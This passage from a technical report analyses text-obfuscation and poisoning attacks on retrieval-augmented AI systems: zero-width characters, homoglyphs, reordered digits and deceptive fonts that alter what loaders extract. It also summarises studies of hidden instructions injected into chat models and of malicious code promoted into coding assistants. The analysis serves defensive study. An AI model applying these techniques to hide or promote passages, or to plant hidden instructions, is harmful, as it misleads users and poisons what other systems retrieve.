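| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.28 | 55.8 | 35.8 | 29.6 |
| Marker | 0.28 | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 |
| GOT | 0.27 | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 |

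Even with the best OCR system, the whole RAG system lost 14% of its score. Misread letters don't explain all of that loss. For example, MinerU and Marker can't read charts, so questions about charts fail because the data is missing. On questions about plain text, which are closer to the refund example, the best whole-system score was 41.4, 8% below the 45.0 for the corrected transcript.

The number of wrong characters is a poor guide to how much OCR errors harm retrieval. Marker's text was further from the correct transcript than MinerU's, but it gave better retrieval. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, a benchmark of 11 difficult document types by Sun, Wangdexian and colleagues, likewise argues that character-level scores don't adequately measure how well a RAG system will work.

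To measure how worsening OCR errors affect performance, Zhang and colleagues degraded the page images with eight kinds of distortion, such as watermarks and thickened or thinned strokes. They adjusted the distortions until a second person could no longer tell the altered pages from naturally damaged ones, then ran three OCR systems on the pages at three levels of severity. At the worst level, where errors affected the evidence for more than 60% of the questions, most retrieval methods and language models lost nearly half their performance.

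Dense retrieval, which matches text by meaning, gave no protection against OCR errors. The performance of both the dense retriever BGE-M3 and the keyword-based BM25 declined steadily as errors increased. A larger language model helped a little, with Qwen2-72B correctly answering 3.5% more of the questions than Qwen2-7B despite OCR errors.

Formatting errors, such as stray LaTeX commands and inconsistent table markup, had little effect on plain-text questions, but they reduced BGE-M3's retrieval score by up to 12.7% on questions about tables, formulas and charts.

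An attack could do less damage than these averages suggest, because an attacker may control only one file, whereas severe distortion damages most of the collection. But it could also do more, since an attacker would target the digit that determines the answer, while natural errors fall anywhere on the page. OHRBench may not register such a change, because it counts a question as affected only if at most 95% of the evidence survives in the OCR text. If that comparison works character by character, "Refunds are paid within 80 days." preserves 31 of the original 32 characters, or 97%, so the question counts as unaffected even though the answer is now wrong.

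### Models that read the page image directly

Some RAG systems skip text extraction and store a screenshot of each page instead. They use an embedding model that accepts images to find the relevant screenshot, then pass it to a language model that also accepts images. Like OCR, these systems work from glyphs, so invisible characters, identical-looking homoglyphs and reordered digits don't affect them. They also produce no OCR text, so misread words in it can't affect the search.

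Attackers can still target the pixels. The image models are also neural networks, so someone with access to their parameters can search for small pixel changes that alter their output, much as Song and Shmatikov did with Tesseract. *One Pic Is All It Takes* demonstrates that a single malicious image added to the collection can poison a screenshot-based system. This is a different attack from making a model misread one number on a genuine page.

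Accidental damage may be less of a problem for these models. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 in the OHRBench table are general vision-language models, and Qwen had the best overall score. Zhang and colleagues checked Qwen's output by hand and suggested that its knowledge of language made it more robust on historical and distorted pages. But it did poorly on high-resolution pages such as newspapers, and often failed to join paragraphs in the right order. It scored 8.8 on questions that depended on that order, while MinerU scored 17.8. In these tests the models transcribed pages for an ordinary text-based system, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how well they would answer from a screenshot.

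Ordinary OCR also produces a transcript that people can check against the page, for example by searching it for "80 days". A system that answers directly from the image may never produce a transcript, so a misread number might first appear in the answer to a customer.

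## What survives extraction from DOCX, HTML and PDF files

When a loader doesn't use OCR, the file's format affects whether an altered character reaches the search index. DOCX and HTML files store code points, which a loader can copy. A PDF stores glyphs and their positions, so the loader has to work out the characters they represent and their reading order. Altered characters should therefore pass through DOCX and HTML unchanged unless the loader cleans the text. In a PDF they can survive, disappear or turn into other characters.

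### DOCX files

The XML in a DOCX file divides the text into paragraphs, and each paragraph into runs, which are stretches of text with the same formatting. A text element inside each run holds the characters. In simplified form, the refund sentence looks like this:

`<w:p><w:r><w:t>Refunds are paid within 30 days.</w:t></w:r></w:p>`

An extractor reads the text elements in order and joins their contents. XML allows zero-width characters, Cyrillic letters, combining marks and bidirectional controls, so all of them reach the output:

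| Technique | A person reads | The extractor returns |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | Refunds | Ref·unds |
| Homoglyph | Refunds | Rеfunds, with a Cyrillic е |
| Diacritic | Rẹfunds | Rẹfunds |
| Reordering | 30 | 03, between two invisible controls |

The dot again stands for U+200B.

DOCX also has an override element that works like HTML's bdo. If an attacker stores the "30" in "Refunds are paid within 30 days." as "03" inside this element, Word still shows "30", and the file needs no control characters. An extractor that collects every text element returns "03", while one that reads only the runs directly inside the paragraph skips the number and returns "Refunds are paid within days."

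Microsoft Word often starts a new run in the middle of a word, for example after someone edits that word. An extractor that put a space between runs would split "Refunds" in two, but it would also damage so many ordinary documents that its users would soon notice.

### HTML files

An HTML loader parses the file into a tree of nested elements, such as headings and paragraphs, and then collects the text they contain. The four techniques give the same results as in DOCX.

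HTML also lets an author write a character as a numeric reference. For example, `R&#x435;funds` encodes a Cyrillic е using only characters found on an English keyboard. The parser converts the reference to the letter when it builds the tree, so a scan for unusual characters has to check the extracted text. DOCX files can use the same kind of reference.

Loaders often reduce consecutive spaces or line breaks in web text to one. This leaves zero-width spaces (U+200B) in place because, despite the name, Unicode doesn't class them as white space.

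A web page can also split a word without any invisible character. The wbr element marks where a line may break, so `Ref<wbr>unds` appears on the page as "Refunds", but the parsed HTML tree holds "Ref" and "unds" as separate pieces of text. Beautiful Soup, a popular Python library for reading HTML, puts nothing between pieces by default and returns "Refunds". Programmers can set it to add a space, which keeps neighbouring table cells from running together but turns this word into "Ref unds".

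Some loaders open the page in a browser to run its scripts, then copy the visible text. This leaves out text that the page's styling hides, but it doesn't correct reordered text. The browser reorders characters only when it draws them, so a stored "03" that appears as "30" is still extracted as "03".

### How software gets characters from a PDF

The drawing instructions in a PDF identify each glyph by a numbered code, which need not have anything to do with Unicode. *Extraction of Text Content*, a section of the PDF standard, lists ways to convert the codes to characters, in order of priority:

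1. If the font has a ToUnicode map, which is a table of codes and the characters they represent, the software uses that.
2. If the font uses a standard encoding or standard glyph names, the software looks up the character in a published list.
3. If the font uses a standard collection of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, the software uses the published table for that collection.

If none of these works, there is no way to tell what a code represents, and the software may output any character.

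In a PDF of the altered policy, part of the ToUnicode map might look like this (the codes are invented):

| Code in the PDF | Glyph on the page | Character in the map |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | R | U+0052 |
| 87 | е | U+0435 |
| 31 | f | U+0066 |

A code can also map to several characters. For example, a font may draw "ffi" as one joined glyph, and the map turns it back into three letters.

The author can also attach an entry called ActualText to part of a page, which gives that part's text directly. This is useful when the glyphs alone don't identify the characters, but nothing forces the entry to match what the page shows. PDFium, the PDF library in Google's Chrome browser, used to ignore an ActualText entry if the current font lacked any of its characters. Its developers removed that check, as they explain in *Current font need not contain part of ActualText*. They thought it might have been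 meant to reduce phishing, but that an attacker could easily get around it by adding mappings to the font.

### The four techniques in a PDF

Much depends on the software that created the PDF, because it chooses the codes and writes the map before any loader opens the file. The format allows these outcomes:

| Change to the sentence | What an extractor may return |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space in "Refunds" | Ref·unds, Ref unds or Refunds |
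| Cyrillic е in "Refunds" | Rеfunds or Refunds, and sometimes a Cyrillic е in "are" as well |
| Dot below the e | Rẹfunds, Re.funds or Refunds |
| "30" stored as "03" | 03 or 30 |

Software can turn a zero-width space into an ordinary one while laying out the page. Firefox, Chrome and LibreOffice use the HarfBuzz library to choose glyphs for text. According to *Setting buffer properties* in the HarfBuzz manual, the library normally replaces invisible characters with the font's space glyph, at zero width. If the font has no space glyph, HarfBuzz deletes the characters, a behaviour Esfahbod (2013) added in *Fix hiding of default_ignorables if font doesn't have space glyph*. Programs can turn the replacement off.

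The page looks the same in every case. But if the PDF contains the space glyph and maps it to U+0020, the ordinary space, an extractor may return "Ref unds". If the word had a zero-width space between every two letters, it may return "R e f u n d s". Deleting zero-width characters can't repair either version, because the extracted text no longer contains any.

Homoglyphs in a PDF survive extraction if the Latin e and the Cyrillic е have separate codes. But some fonts use one glyph for both letters, and the software that creates the PDF may give that glyph a single code. A ToUnicode map has only one entry per code, so both letters are then extracted as the same character. If the entry is U+0065, the homoglyph becomes a Latin e and "Refunds" is searchable again. If it is U+0435, every e in that font becomes Cyrillic, including the one in "are", which the attacker did not change. The software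 can avoid this problem by using two codes for the glyph or by adding ActualText, and the PDFium developers mention shared glyphs as a legitimate reason to use ActualText.

In a PDF, a letter and its diacritic may be one glyph or two. If the font has a single glyph for ẹ, its code can map to U+1EB9, and the marked letter survives extraction. Otherwise the file may contain an e and a separately positioned dot, and the extractor has to place the dot in the text. LaTeX, a typesetting system common in science, may draw the dot as an ordinary full stop below the letter. An extractor can then return "Re.funds", which a person might take for a scanning error.

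Reordering is the technique that a PDF is most likely to undo. The bidirectional algorithm runs during layout, so the finished page has a 3 with a 0 to its right, as the reader sees it. The file may still draw the digits in their stored order:

| Order in the file | Digit | Distance from the left edge |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn first | 0 | 306 points |
| Drawn second | 3 | 300 points |

An extractor that follows the drawing order returns "03", but one that sorts the glyphs by position returns "30", and the attack fails. Many programs write the glyphs from left to right, in which case both methods return "30". Likewise, a word stored as "sdnufeR" can come out of a PDF as "Refunds".

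Extractors differ in the order in which they return text. By default, the widely used program pdftotext tries to undo the layout and return text in reading order, according to Ubuntu's manual. Its "raw" option keeps the order in the file, but the manual no longer recommends it. The PDF Association, an industry body, warns that search software that follows only file order will miss some matches. It advises using the logical order that tagged PDFs provide, or estimating one if there are no tags.

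That advice concerns ordinary problems like text in columns. Tags usually give the order of headings and paragraphs, not of single digits, so they may not show whether a number is 30 or 03. If the software that created the PDF copied the stored characters into an ActualText entry, an extractor that uses the entry will return "03" even though the glyphs are in the right places.

### The loader experiment

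Castagnaro and colleagues report a 74.4% success rate across 357 scenarios and five document loaders, the broadest published measure of whether such changes survive extraction. They used an automated toolkit of 19 techniques, including both obfuscation and injection. The paper's abstract doesn't break the rate down by technique, loader or format, and it doesn't name the loaders or define success.

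Without the separate figures, the total is weak evidence of how well obfuscation works. If half of the scenarios were obfuscation, its success rate could be anywhere from 49% to 100%. A low rate would mean that loaders often repair altered characters and that hidden text accounts for most of the successes, while a high rate would mean the opposite.

The definition of success matters because injection and obfuscation need different results from extraction. An injection succeeds at this stage if the hidden text appears in the output. For obfuscation, success could mean that the altered characters come through exactly as the attacker wrote them, or only that the original words don't. If a loader returned "Ref unds", the attack would fail under the stricter definition but succeed under the looser one.

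The 357 scenarios probably include several versions of some techniques, because 19 techniques, five loaders and three formats make only 285 combinations. The 74.4% success rate may be an average of several rates, or the researchers may have counted partial successes, since 265 successes out of 357 would be 74.2% and 266 would be 74.5%.

The public code doesn't supply the missing information. Pajola's toolkit lists 16 variants, seven of obfuscation and nine of injection, but the experiment has 19. Three of the nine injection variants are placeholders.

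### A test of PDF parsers in 2026

*Ultraviolet* (2026), by the software company OneOffTech, reports how each of ten parsers handled one PDF containing several kinds of hidden text, including zero-width characters and homoglyphs. The company ran some parsers with more than one setting or version, for a total of 13 configurations. The test didn't cover diacritics or reordering.

OneOffTech marked a result as "mitigated" if the parser kept the invisible text out of its output without special settings, and as "partially" if some of it remained:

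| Zero-width characters | Homoglyphs | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigated | Mitigated | LLMWhisperer |
| Partially | Partially | LlamaParse (agent tier), LiteParse 1.5, Docling with docling_parse, pdfminer, PdfAct, PDF Plumber |
| Partially | Blank | LlamaParse (cost-effective tier), LiteParse 2.0, Docling with pypdfium, Unstructured |
| Blank | Blank | PyMuPDF, pypdfium |

One configuration fully mitigated zero-width characters, ten let some through, and two have blank cells. For homoglyphs, the counts are one, six and six.

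OneOffTech doesn't define the blank cells. They probably mean that all of the altered text came through. The article reports that most open-source parsers returned the invisible text, and every cell except LLMWhisperer's is blank in the results for text hidden by its colour, so a blank is unlikely to mean that the parser removed the text. It could also mean that OneOffTech has no result for that cell.

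The label "partially" is also vague. It could mean that a parser kept some kinds of zero-width character and dropped others, or that it kept some occurrences of each. OneOffTech also found that the invisible characters sometimes came out as visible spaces that split words. HarfBuzz replaces invisible characters, which would explain the spaces if the software that made the PDF used HarfBuzz, but the article doesn't identify that software or the parsers that returned the spaces.

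The labels fit homoglyphs poorly because homoglyphs are visible. A parser might keep a Cyrillic е out of its output by replacing it with a Latin e or by dropping it, but only the replacement would make "Refunds" searchable again.

LLMWhisperer was the only parser to mitigate both techniques. OneOffTech suggests that some cloud parsers avoid these attacks because they turn the page into an image and run OCR on it, which would explain LLMWhisperer's result. Having OCR available isn't enough, since both versions of LiteParse ran with Tesseract and still let characters through, presumably because they also used the text layer.

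Small differences in software changed the results. Docling let some homoglyphs through with one of its PDF readers, but the cell for the other is blank, and the two versions of LiteParse differ in the same way. For zero-width characters, the cell for the pypdfium library on its own is blank, while the one for Docling with pypdfium is marked "partially", so Docling may clean or rearrange what the library returns. A company that knows only the name of its loader can't safely assume these results apply to its setup.

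A test on a single PDF also can't show whether the parsers or the file caused the results. If the software that made the PDF had already replaced zero-width characters with spaces, no parser reading the text layer could have returned the originals. The same sentence in a PDF made by another program might give different results. OneOffTech calls its results a starting point and advises readers to run their own tests. The test is good evidence that parsers extract different text from the same file, but it can't show how often an altered character survives in PDFs generally.

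### Fonts that draw the wrong letters

A malicious font can hide the refund period without unusual characters or reordered text. The file stores "90", the font draws the 9 as a 3, and a person reads "30". A loader that takes the stored characters returns "Refunds are paid within 90 days."

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, explain how this works in TrueType, a common font format. A font numbers its glyphs and finds the one for a character by adding an offset to the character's code:

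glyph number = code + offset.

Suppose the offset for digits is −28. The digit 3 has code 51, so the font draws glyph 23, and 9 has code 57, so the font draws glyph 29. If an attacker changes the offset for 9 to −34, the font draws glyph 23 for that digit too, and the 9 looks like a 3.

All three formats can use a false font, which displays different characters from those stored in the file. DOCX and PDF files can embed fonts to keep the layout the same on every computer, and a web page can load them from a server. In a PDF, a false ToUnicode map would have the same effect as a false font, because the map determines what text an extractor returns without changing the glyphs a person reads.

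Xiong and colleagues used such fonts to hide instructions in web pages and PDFs, then asked chat models about the files. An attack succeeded if the hidden content appeared in the model's answer. One set of instructions promoted a company's slogan and the other a political view:

| Hidden instruction | HTML | PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Company slogan | 46.67% | 70.00% |
| Political view | 20.00% | 63.33% |

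The researchers attribute the lower rates for HTML to interference from the page's markup. But these figures are weak evidence about extraction, because a model can receive an instruction and ignore it. In another test, the success rate was 10% with one copy of the instruction and up to 50% with more copies. Repeating a text shouldn't make it easier to extract, so the models probably caused much of the variation.

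A test with contracts is closer to the refund example. In Tritium's *Noroboto* (2026), a maker of legal software describes an agreement that a person reads as governed by the law of Maryland, while the file stores "Delaware". The two names have the same number of letters, but one false font isn't enough:

| | |
|---|---|
| Stored in the file | D e l a w a r e |
| Drawn on the page | M a r y l a n d |

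The first stored "e" has to look like an "a" and the last like a "d", so the two letters need different fonts, whereas changing a single digit needs only one font.

Every AI platform that Tritium tested gave Delaware as the governing law when given the DOCX file, and most did so with the PDF. Tritium doesn't report how many platforms it tested. It also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it describes a deceptive-font check for its product.

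Malicious fonts can obfuscate text with or without injecting false content. In the Maryland example, a false claim replaces the original word in the extracted text. In another version, Tritium stored characters from Unicode's private-use areas, which have no standard meaning, and had the font draw them as ordinary letters. The extracted text was gibberish, so this version hid the contract's words without adding false ones.

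Capable models overcame the gibberish more easily. ChatGPT 5.5 solved an early version as a simple cipher. After Tritium varied the substitutions, leading models with access to tools still recovered the text by converting the document to images and running OCR. They were less likely to do this when only part of the text was unreadable or when the false text made sense. Tritium suggests that these systems use stored text when it is readable rather than spend resources on OCR, so a plausible "90 days" would give them little reason to check.

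## Effects on retrieval

Altered characters that survive extraction can hide a passage from a search, so that a customer who asks "When are refunds paid?" doesn't get the refund sentence. They can also promote a passage into results that would otherwise have left it out. An attacker can hide a passage by damaging its match with the question in almost any way. Promotion is harder, because the passage has to match the question better than its competitors do.

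### What one word contributes in BM25

In a common version of BM25, the sparse retrieval formula, each word that a passage shares with the question contributes

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b·L/M)).

The first factor is larger for rare words. N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. The second factor depends on f, the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and on the passage's length L relative to the average length M. The constant k₁ limits how much repeating the word adds to the score, and b sets how much length matters.

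Suppose the shop's collection has 1,000 passages, 10 of which contain "refunds". The returns policy uses the word twice and is of average length. With the typical values k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, the first factor is ln(95.33), or 4.56, and the word contributes:

| Occurrences altered | f | Second factor | Contribution of "refunds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.375 | 6.27 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 4.56 |
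| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Altering one of the two occurrences of "refunds" removes only about a quarter of the word's contribution, so an attacker must alter both to remove all of it. Any technique has the same effect if it makes the index store something other than "refunds".

The policy can still match the other words in the question. Suppose it contains "paid" and "are" once each, and that 50 passages in the collection contain "paid" and 900 contain "are". Those words add 2.99 and 0.11 to its score, so altering both occurrences of "refunds" lowers the score from 9.36 to 3.09. Each of the other nine passages about refunds, if they are also of average length, now scores at least 4.66 for that word alone. Their scores rise slightly because one fewer passage contains "refunds". A system that gives the language model five passages would therefore leave the policy out. If no other passage mentioned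 refunds, "paid" might be enough to retrieve the policy.

The altered spelling can also raise the policy's ranking, but only for someone who searches with the same spelling. If no other passage contains "Rеfunds" with a Cyrillic е, BM25 treats it as a very rare word, and two occurrences add 8.94 to the policy's score. Few people would type that spelling, but some might copy it from a page or a message.

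### Why dense retrieval usually loses less

An embedding represents the whole passage, so damaging one word usually leaves much of the match intact. Many embedding models produce one vector, or list of numbers, for each token and then average them. The altered word's share of that average gives a rough idea of the damage. If every word, number and full stop in the original text is one token, the shares are:

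| Form of "Refunds" | Tokens in the word | Share of the refund sentence | Share of a 200-token passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1 | 14% | 0.5% |
| One Cyrillic е | 3 | 33% | 1.5% |
| Zero-width space in every gap | 13 | 68% | 6% |

The same change therefore does more damage when the software splits documents into short chunks. These shares are only a guide, because a model computes each token's vector in the context of the others, so a strange token can also affect its neighbours. Some models also use the vector of a single token instead of an average.

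The embedding shift that Creo and Pudasaini found came from changes throughout the text. Such changes should move an embedding further than altering one word in a long passage would.

A small drop in similarity can still matter because the system passes only the top few passages to the language model. Suppose the current policy's cosine similarity with the question falls from 0.80 to 0.74, and an outdated policy scores 0.76. The current policy then ranks second instead of first, so the model still receives it if the system passes five passages, but not if it passes one. Damaged words can also make dense retrieval worse, as OCR errors did in the OHRBench tests.

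### Which characters reach the embedding

An altered character can change the embedding only if the tokenizer keeps some trace of it. For models built on BERT, this depends partly on whether the model distinguishes capital letters. The "uncased" versions convert text to lowercase and strip accents at the same time:

| Tokenizer | Zero-width space | Cyrillic е | Dot below the e |
|---|---|---|---|
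| BERT, uncased | Deletes it | Produces wrong pieces or an unknown token | Deletes the dot |
| BERT, cased | Deletes it | Produces wrong pieces or an unknown token | Keeps the dot or produces an unknown token |
| Byte-based | Keeps its bytes | Keeps its bytes | Keeps its bytes |

An uncased BERT model receives "refunds" whether the file contains "Ref·unds" or "Rẹfunds", so the embedding doesn't change. Homoglyphs and reordered text remain in all three cases.

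Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025), in *RAG-Pull*, write that models that preserve invisible characters typically work with bytes, and that many other tokenizers turn the characters into unknown tokens. Their examples of the latter include Sentence-BERT and MiniLM, two families of small embedding models. But both commonly use BERT's tokenizer, so they probably delete zero-width characters rather than replace them.

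A company can test its embedding model by embedding a sentence with and without the altered characters. If the two embeddings are identical, the tokenizer has probably discarded the change. A result for one model is weak evidence about another. A sparse index used alongside the embedding model may still store the altered word.

### Search engines and chatbots in 2023

Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, tested hiding and promoting documents on Google, Bing and Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine that companies can run on their own documents. They made copies of the articles in Simple Wikipedia, an edition in easier English that then had 224,219 articles, and altered each copy throughout with one technique. For example, one copy had a zero-width space between every two characters, and another stored the text backwards inside a right-to-left override.

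Elasticsearch indexed every article in every version. To test Google and Bing, the researchers put 100 randomly chosen articles on their own website and asked both companies to index it. After a year of attempts, Google had still not indexed every page, and Bing had indexed fewer than Google.

To measure hiding, they searched for an article's ordinary title among the pages altered with one technique. The attack succeeded if the right article was missing from the first page of results. The figures show the change in percentage points compared with unaltered pages:

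| Technique | Google | Bing | Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1 | 98 | 99 |
| Zero-width joiner | 2 | 98 | 99 |
| Homoglyphs | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Reordering | 100 | 77 | 99 |

Google ignored the zero-width joiner and non-joiner. In *Bad Characters*, Google had returned no results for queries containing zero-width joiners, so the company may have fixed this since.

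Each search covered only altered pages, so clean copies couldn't have outranked the right article. The searches missed articles because the altered text didn't match the query. The researchers had altered every character of the titles and text, so the results don't show that altering one word would hide a page.

Boucher and colleagues call promotion "surfacing" and describe how it could spread false medical claims. An attacker publishes pages about an unproven drug, puts invisible characters in its name, and uses the same spelling in social media posts. Anyone who copies the name from a post into a search engine finds the attacker's pages, because no other pages spell it that way.

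To test this, the researchers searched all versions together for an altered title. The attack succeeded if the article altered in the same way appeared on the first page. Again, the figures are differences from unaltered text:

| Technique | Google | Bing | Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | +6 | −11 | −98 |
| Zero-width non-joiner | +6 | −5 | +1 |
| Zero-width joiner | −5 | −25 | +1 |
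| Homoglyphs | +58 | −27 | +1 |
| Reordering | +59 | +2 | +1 |

A figure near zero means the attack worked, because searches for the altered title returned the altered page about as often as searches for the unaltered title returned the unaltered page. Google's large positive figures partly reflect a weak baseline. The researchers suspect that Google treated the unaltered pages and those with joiners or non-joiners as duplicates and showed only one, so the unaltered page was often missing.

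In Elasticsearch, surfacing failed only when zero-width spaces were used. The researchers concluded that Elasticsearch ignores these characters in queries, but it may instead split words at each one, as Unicode's rules allow. Every altered article would then consist of single letters, and searching for a few letters could hardly distinguish between articles.

A third measure, disruption, compares the results for a question with the results for an altered version of it:

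disruption = 1 − |S ∩ S′| / |S|,

where S is the set of pages found with the original question and S′ the set found with the altered one. The score is 0 if all the original results remain and 1 if none do. The researchers took 100 questions from a public dataset and searched the open web with up to nine changes at random places in each. With nine changes, disruption on Google was 2% for the joiner, 21% for the non-joiner, 68% for the zero-width space, 77% for homoglyphs and 99% for reordering. On Bing it ranged from 61% to 98%.

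Many of the altered queries on Bing returned the same unrelated pages. One page, which had spaces inside its words, appeared 121 times in the results for 74 different queries. Another was a damaged PDF on a NASA website. Bing had apparently matched broken words in the queries with broken words on the pages.

The researchers also gave the altered article titles to two chatbots that searched the web, Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard. They compared the cited sources using the disruption score and the answers using chrF:

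| Technique | Change in Bing's sources | Change in Bard's sources | Change in Bing's text | Change in Bard's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 23% | 37% | 30% | 61% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 18% | 28% | 35% | 53% |
| Zero-width joiner | 27% | 23% | 36% | 52% |
| Homoglyphs | 93% | 100% | 85% | 88% |
| Reordering | 100% | 100% | 92% | 94% |

These changes were in the user's message, so the chatbot results give little direct evidence about altered documents. A test of Grammarly's plagiarism checker is closer to retrieval, because the checker has to find a match for an altered text. It didn't recognize any of 50 quotations when they were altered with any of the five techniques in the table.

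No one appears to have published a repeat of these tests, and the commercial services have had three years to change, so the results are best treated as historical. The Elasticsearch test is the most relevant to RAG and the easiest to repeat, since anyone can install the software and index an altered document. The study didn't cover diacritics or OCR poisoning.

### Hiding evidence from a fact-checker

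*Fact-Saboteurs* measured hiding in a system closer to RAG, one that checks claims against Wikipedia. A BERT-based retriever ranks sentences by relevance, and a verifier model uses the top five to classify the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

The attack replaced up to five of the most relevant sentences with altered copies. An algorithm searched for changes that lowered a substitute verifier's confidence in the correct verdict in one version, and the sentence's retrieval score in the other.

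| Attack | Limit on changes | Altered sentences still retrieved | Accuracy on supported claims | Accuracy on refuted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Homoglyphs, aimed at the verifier | 5 | 55.2% | 39.6% | 50.3% |
| Reordering, aimed at the verifier | 5 | 55.1% | 37.8% | 49.5% |
| Homoglyphs, aimed at the retriever | 5 | 31.5% | 62.3% | 60.5% |
| Homoglyphs, aimed at the retriever | 12 | 16.5% | 25.9% | 42.6% |

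Without the attack, the system would presumably have retrieved nearly all of these sentences, because the attacker had chosen them from its own top results. In all four attacks, more than 80% of the changed verdicts became "not enough information", which is expected when evidence disappears.

With a limit of five changes, the attack on the retriever hid more sentences than the attack on the verifier but did less damage to the verdicts. Sentences altered to mislead the verifier could still harm the verdict after the system retrieved them, so altered characters can spoil an answer without hiding a passage.

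The attack on the retriever usually changed words that the sentence shared with the claim, such as its main subject and sometimes prepositions. BM25 would also fail to match the changed words. The attack worked about as well when the researchers reworded the claims afterwards, with accuracy on supported claims at 27.0% for the original wording and 27.6% for the new wording. An attacker may therefore be able to hide a passage without knowing exactly how people will ask about it.

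The attacker didn't need the system's own retriever to choose which sentences to alter. When the attacker used a different, weaker retriever, the verifier's accuracy on supported claims under the homoglyph attack was 43.1%, compared with 39.6% in the original test. Altering only one sentence per claim still reduced accuracy across supported and refuted claims to 53.7%, compared with 45.0% when the attacker could alter five.

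The attack had almost no effect when the altered sentences were added alongside the original evidence instead of replacing it. Accuracy on supported claims was 88.3%, nearly the same as without an attack.

### Promoting malicious code

Stambolic and colleagues studied promotion in AI coding assistants that search a collection of programs for examples. Their attacker adds one harmful code snippet containing invisible characters to the collection. The attacker may also be able to alter the programmer's query, for instance by running a website that offers prompts for people to copy.

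The researchers tested a code retriever from Salesforce on three datasets: 256 examples from Python Alpaca, 239 in Java and 424 Python examples from CyberNative. For Python Alpaca and Java, the harmful snippet was a short program that downloads and runs a script. For CyberNative, they used four snippets with different security flaws. When they altered only the document or only the query, an algorithm used the retriever's similarity scores to choose the invisible characters and their positions. When they altered both, they instead repeated the same invisible character throughout both texts.

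The harmful snippet reached the top five results in the following percentages of cases:

| Dataset and snippet | Only the document altered | Only the query altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python Alpaca | 17.19% | 23.44% | 100% |
| Java | 0% | 99.58% | 100% |
| CyberNative, command injection | 16.51% | 44.08% | 100% |
| CyberNative, insecure password check | 1.90% | 4.96% | 100% |
| CyberNative, database injection | 3.03% | 2.13% | 100% |
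| CyberNative, unsafe loading of data | 3.06% | 1.90% | 100% |

Altering the query is more effective than altering the document for four of the six snippets, and the differences for the other two are small. The paper describes altering the query as consistently more effective.

The reason for the asymmetry is that the query takes part in every comparison. Some invented cosines show how this works:

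| Change | Query and harmful snippet | Query and best genuine snippet | Which ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.75 | Genuine |
| Document altered | 0.50 | 0.75 | Genuine |
| Query altered | 0.50 | 0.48 | Harmful |
| Both altered | 0.90 | 0.45 | Harmful |

Altering the harmful snippet can raise its score but leaves the genuine snippets' scores unchanged, so its score must still exceed theirs. Altering the query raises the harmful snippet's score and lowers the others. If the query and the harmful snippet both contain the same invisible character many times, their embeddings become similar even if the rest of their text has little in common.

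When an attacker controls only the document, a passage is easier to hide than to promote. The competitors' scores do not change, so a passage that loses enough of its score ranks below them.

The percentages in the table probably overstate the effect of the invisible characters, because they include cases in which the unaltered snippet would have reached the top five anyway. The researchers say this explains much of the success for several CyberNative snippets. For CyberNative, they also tried several amounts of alteration and counted the best result for each case.

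Another test used pairs of nearly identical Java programs, one safe and one vulnerable. The retriever ranked the safe version higher for about 80% of the original queries. After the researchers inserted invisible characters amounting to 5% of the query, often only two or three, it ranked the vulnerable version higher in most cases. Small changes in similarity matter most when two documents are nearly identical, as the current and outdated versions of a returns policy might be.

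### From retrieval to generated code

Stambolic and colleagues then gave the retrieved snippets to Codestral-22B, a language model for programming, and checked whether the harmful code appeared in its output. With both query and document altered, it appeared in these percentages of all cases:

| Snippets given to the model | Python Alpaca | Java | CyberNative, range for four snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
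| 1 | 98.44% | 83.68% | 43.16% to 67.92% |
| 3 | 51.17% | 26.36% | 32.31% to 54.01% |
| 5 | 48.83% | 8.79% | 30.90% to 55.42% |

The paper's introduction gives the highest rate as 99.44%, but its results table has 98.44%.

For Python Alpaca and Java, the search returned the harmful snippet every time, so retrieval doesn't explain the decline. With five snippets instead of only the harmful one, the model could use genuine code that suited the request better. The rates for CyberNative also fell between one snippet and three, but some rose again at five.

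The rates were much lower when the attacker altered only the document. On Python Alpaca with five snippets, the search returned the harmful code in 17.19% of cases, but the code reached the output in only 2.00%. The highest rate for any dataset was 7.99%, and the rate for Java was zero.

Even these figures may be too high for ordinary systems. For Python Alpaca and Java, the researchers told the model in the prompt that the retrieved code was fully trusted and safe, and instructed it to use every snippet. They also detected most of the harmful code by searching for telltale strings. For command injection, they counted any use of Python's eval(), which can appear in code that doesn't come from the attacker's snippet.

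### Why the code results may not apply to prose

The experiments used only one retriever, which had to preserve invisible characters because a text retriever that deletes them would give the attacker no influence over the embedding. The collections were also small. The top five results in a set of 256 snippets are the top 2%, whereas a company's collection might contain thousands of competing passages.

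The genuine passage probably has a stronger advantage when the question is about prose than when it is about code. A programmer's request is in English and the matching snippet is mostly code, so the two may share few words. "When are refunds paid?" shares three words with the refund sentence, and a promoted passage would have to rank above that sentence despite the shared words. The Python Alpaca snippet also had an unusual advantage, because a short program presented as a fix for any problem can suit many requests. Few passages in a company's documents could plausibly answer so many questions.

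Altering the query worked in 99.58% of Java cases but only 23.44% of Python Alpaca cases, even though the harmful snippets did the same thing. The researchers suggest that the Java queries were shorter and more alike, or that the retriever had been trained on more Java, but they couldn't identify the cause.

An attacker can put invisible characters anywhere in a prose document, such as a returns policy. Code has to keep working after the change, so in Python the researchers could put them only in comments, quoted text and names the programmer had chosen.

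## Effects on generated answers

When a search finds an altered passage, the system gives it to the language model along with the user's question. The passage doesn't always influence the answer. In the *RAG-Pull* experiments, harmful code often reached the model without appearing in its output.

### Five possible outcomes

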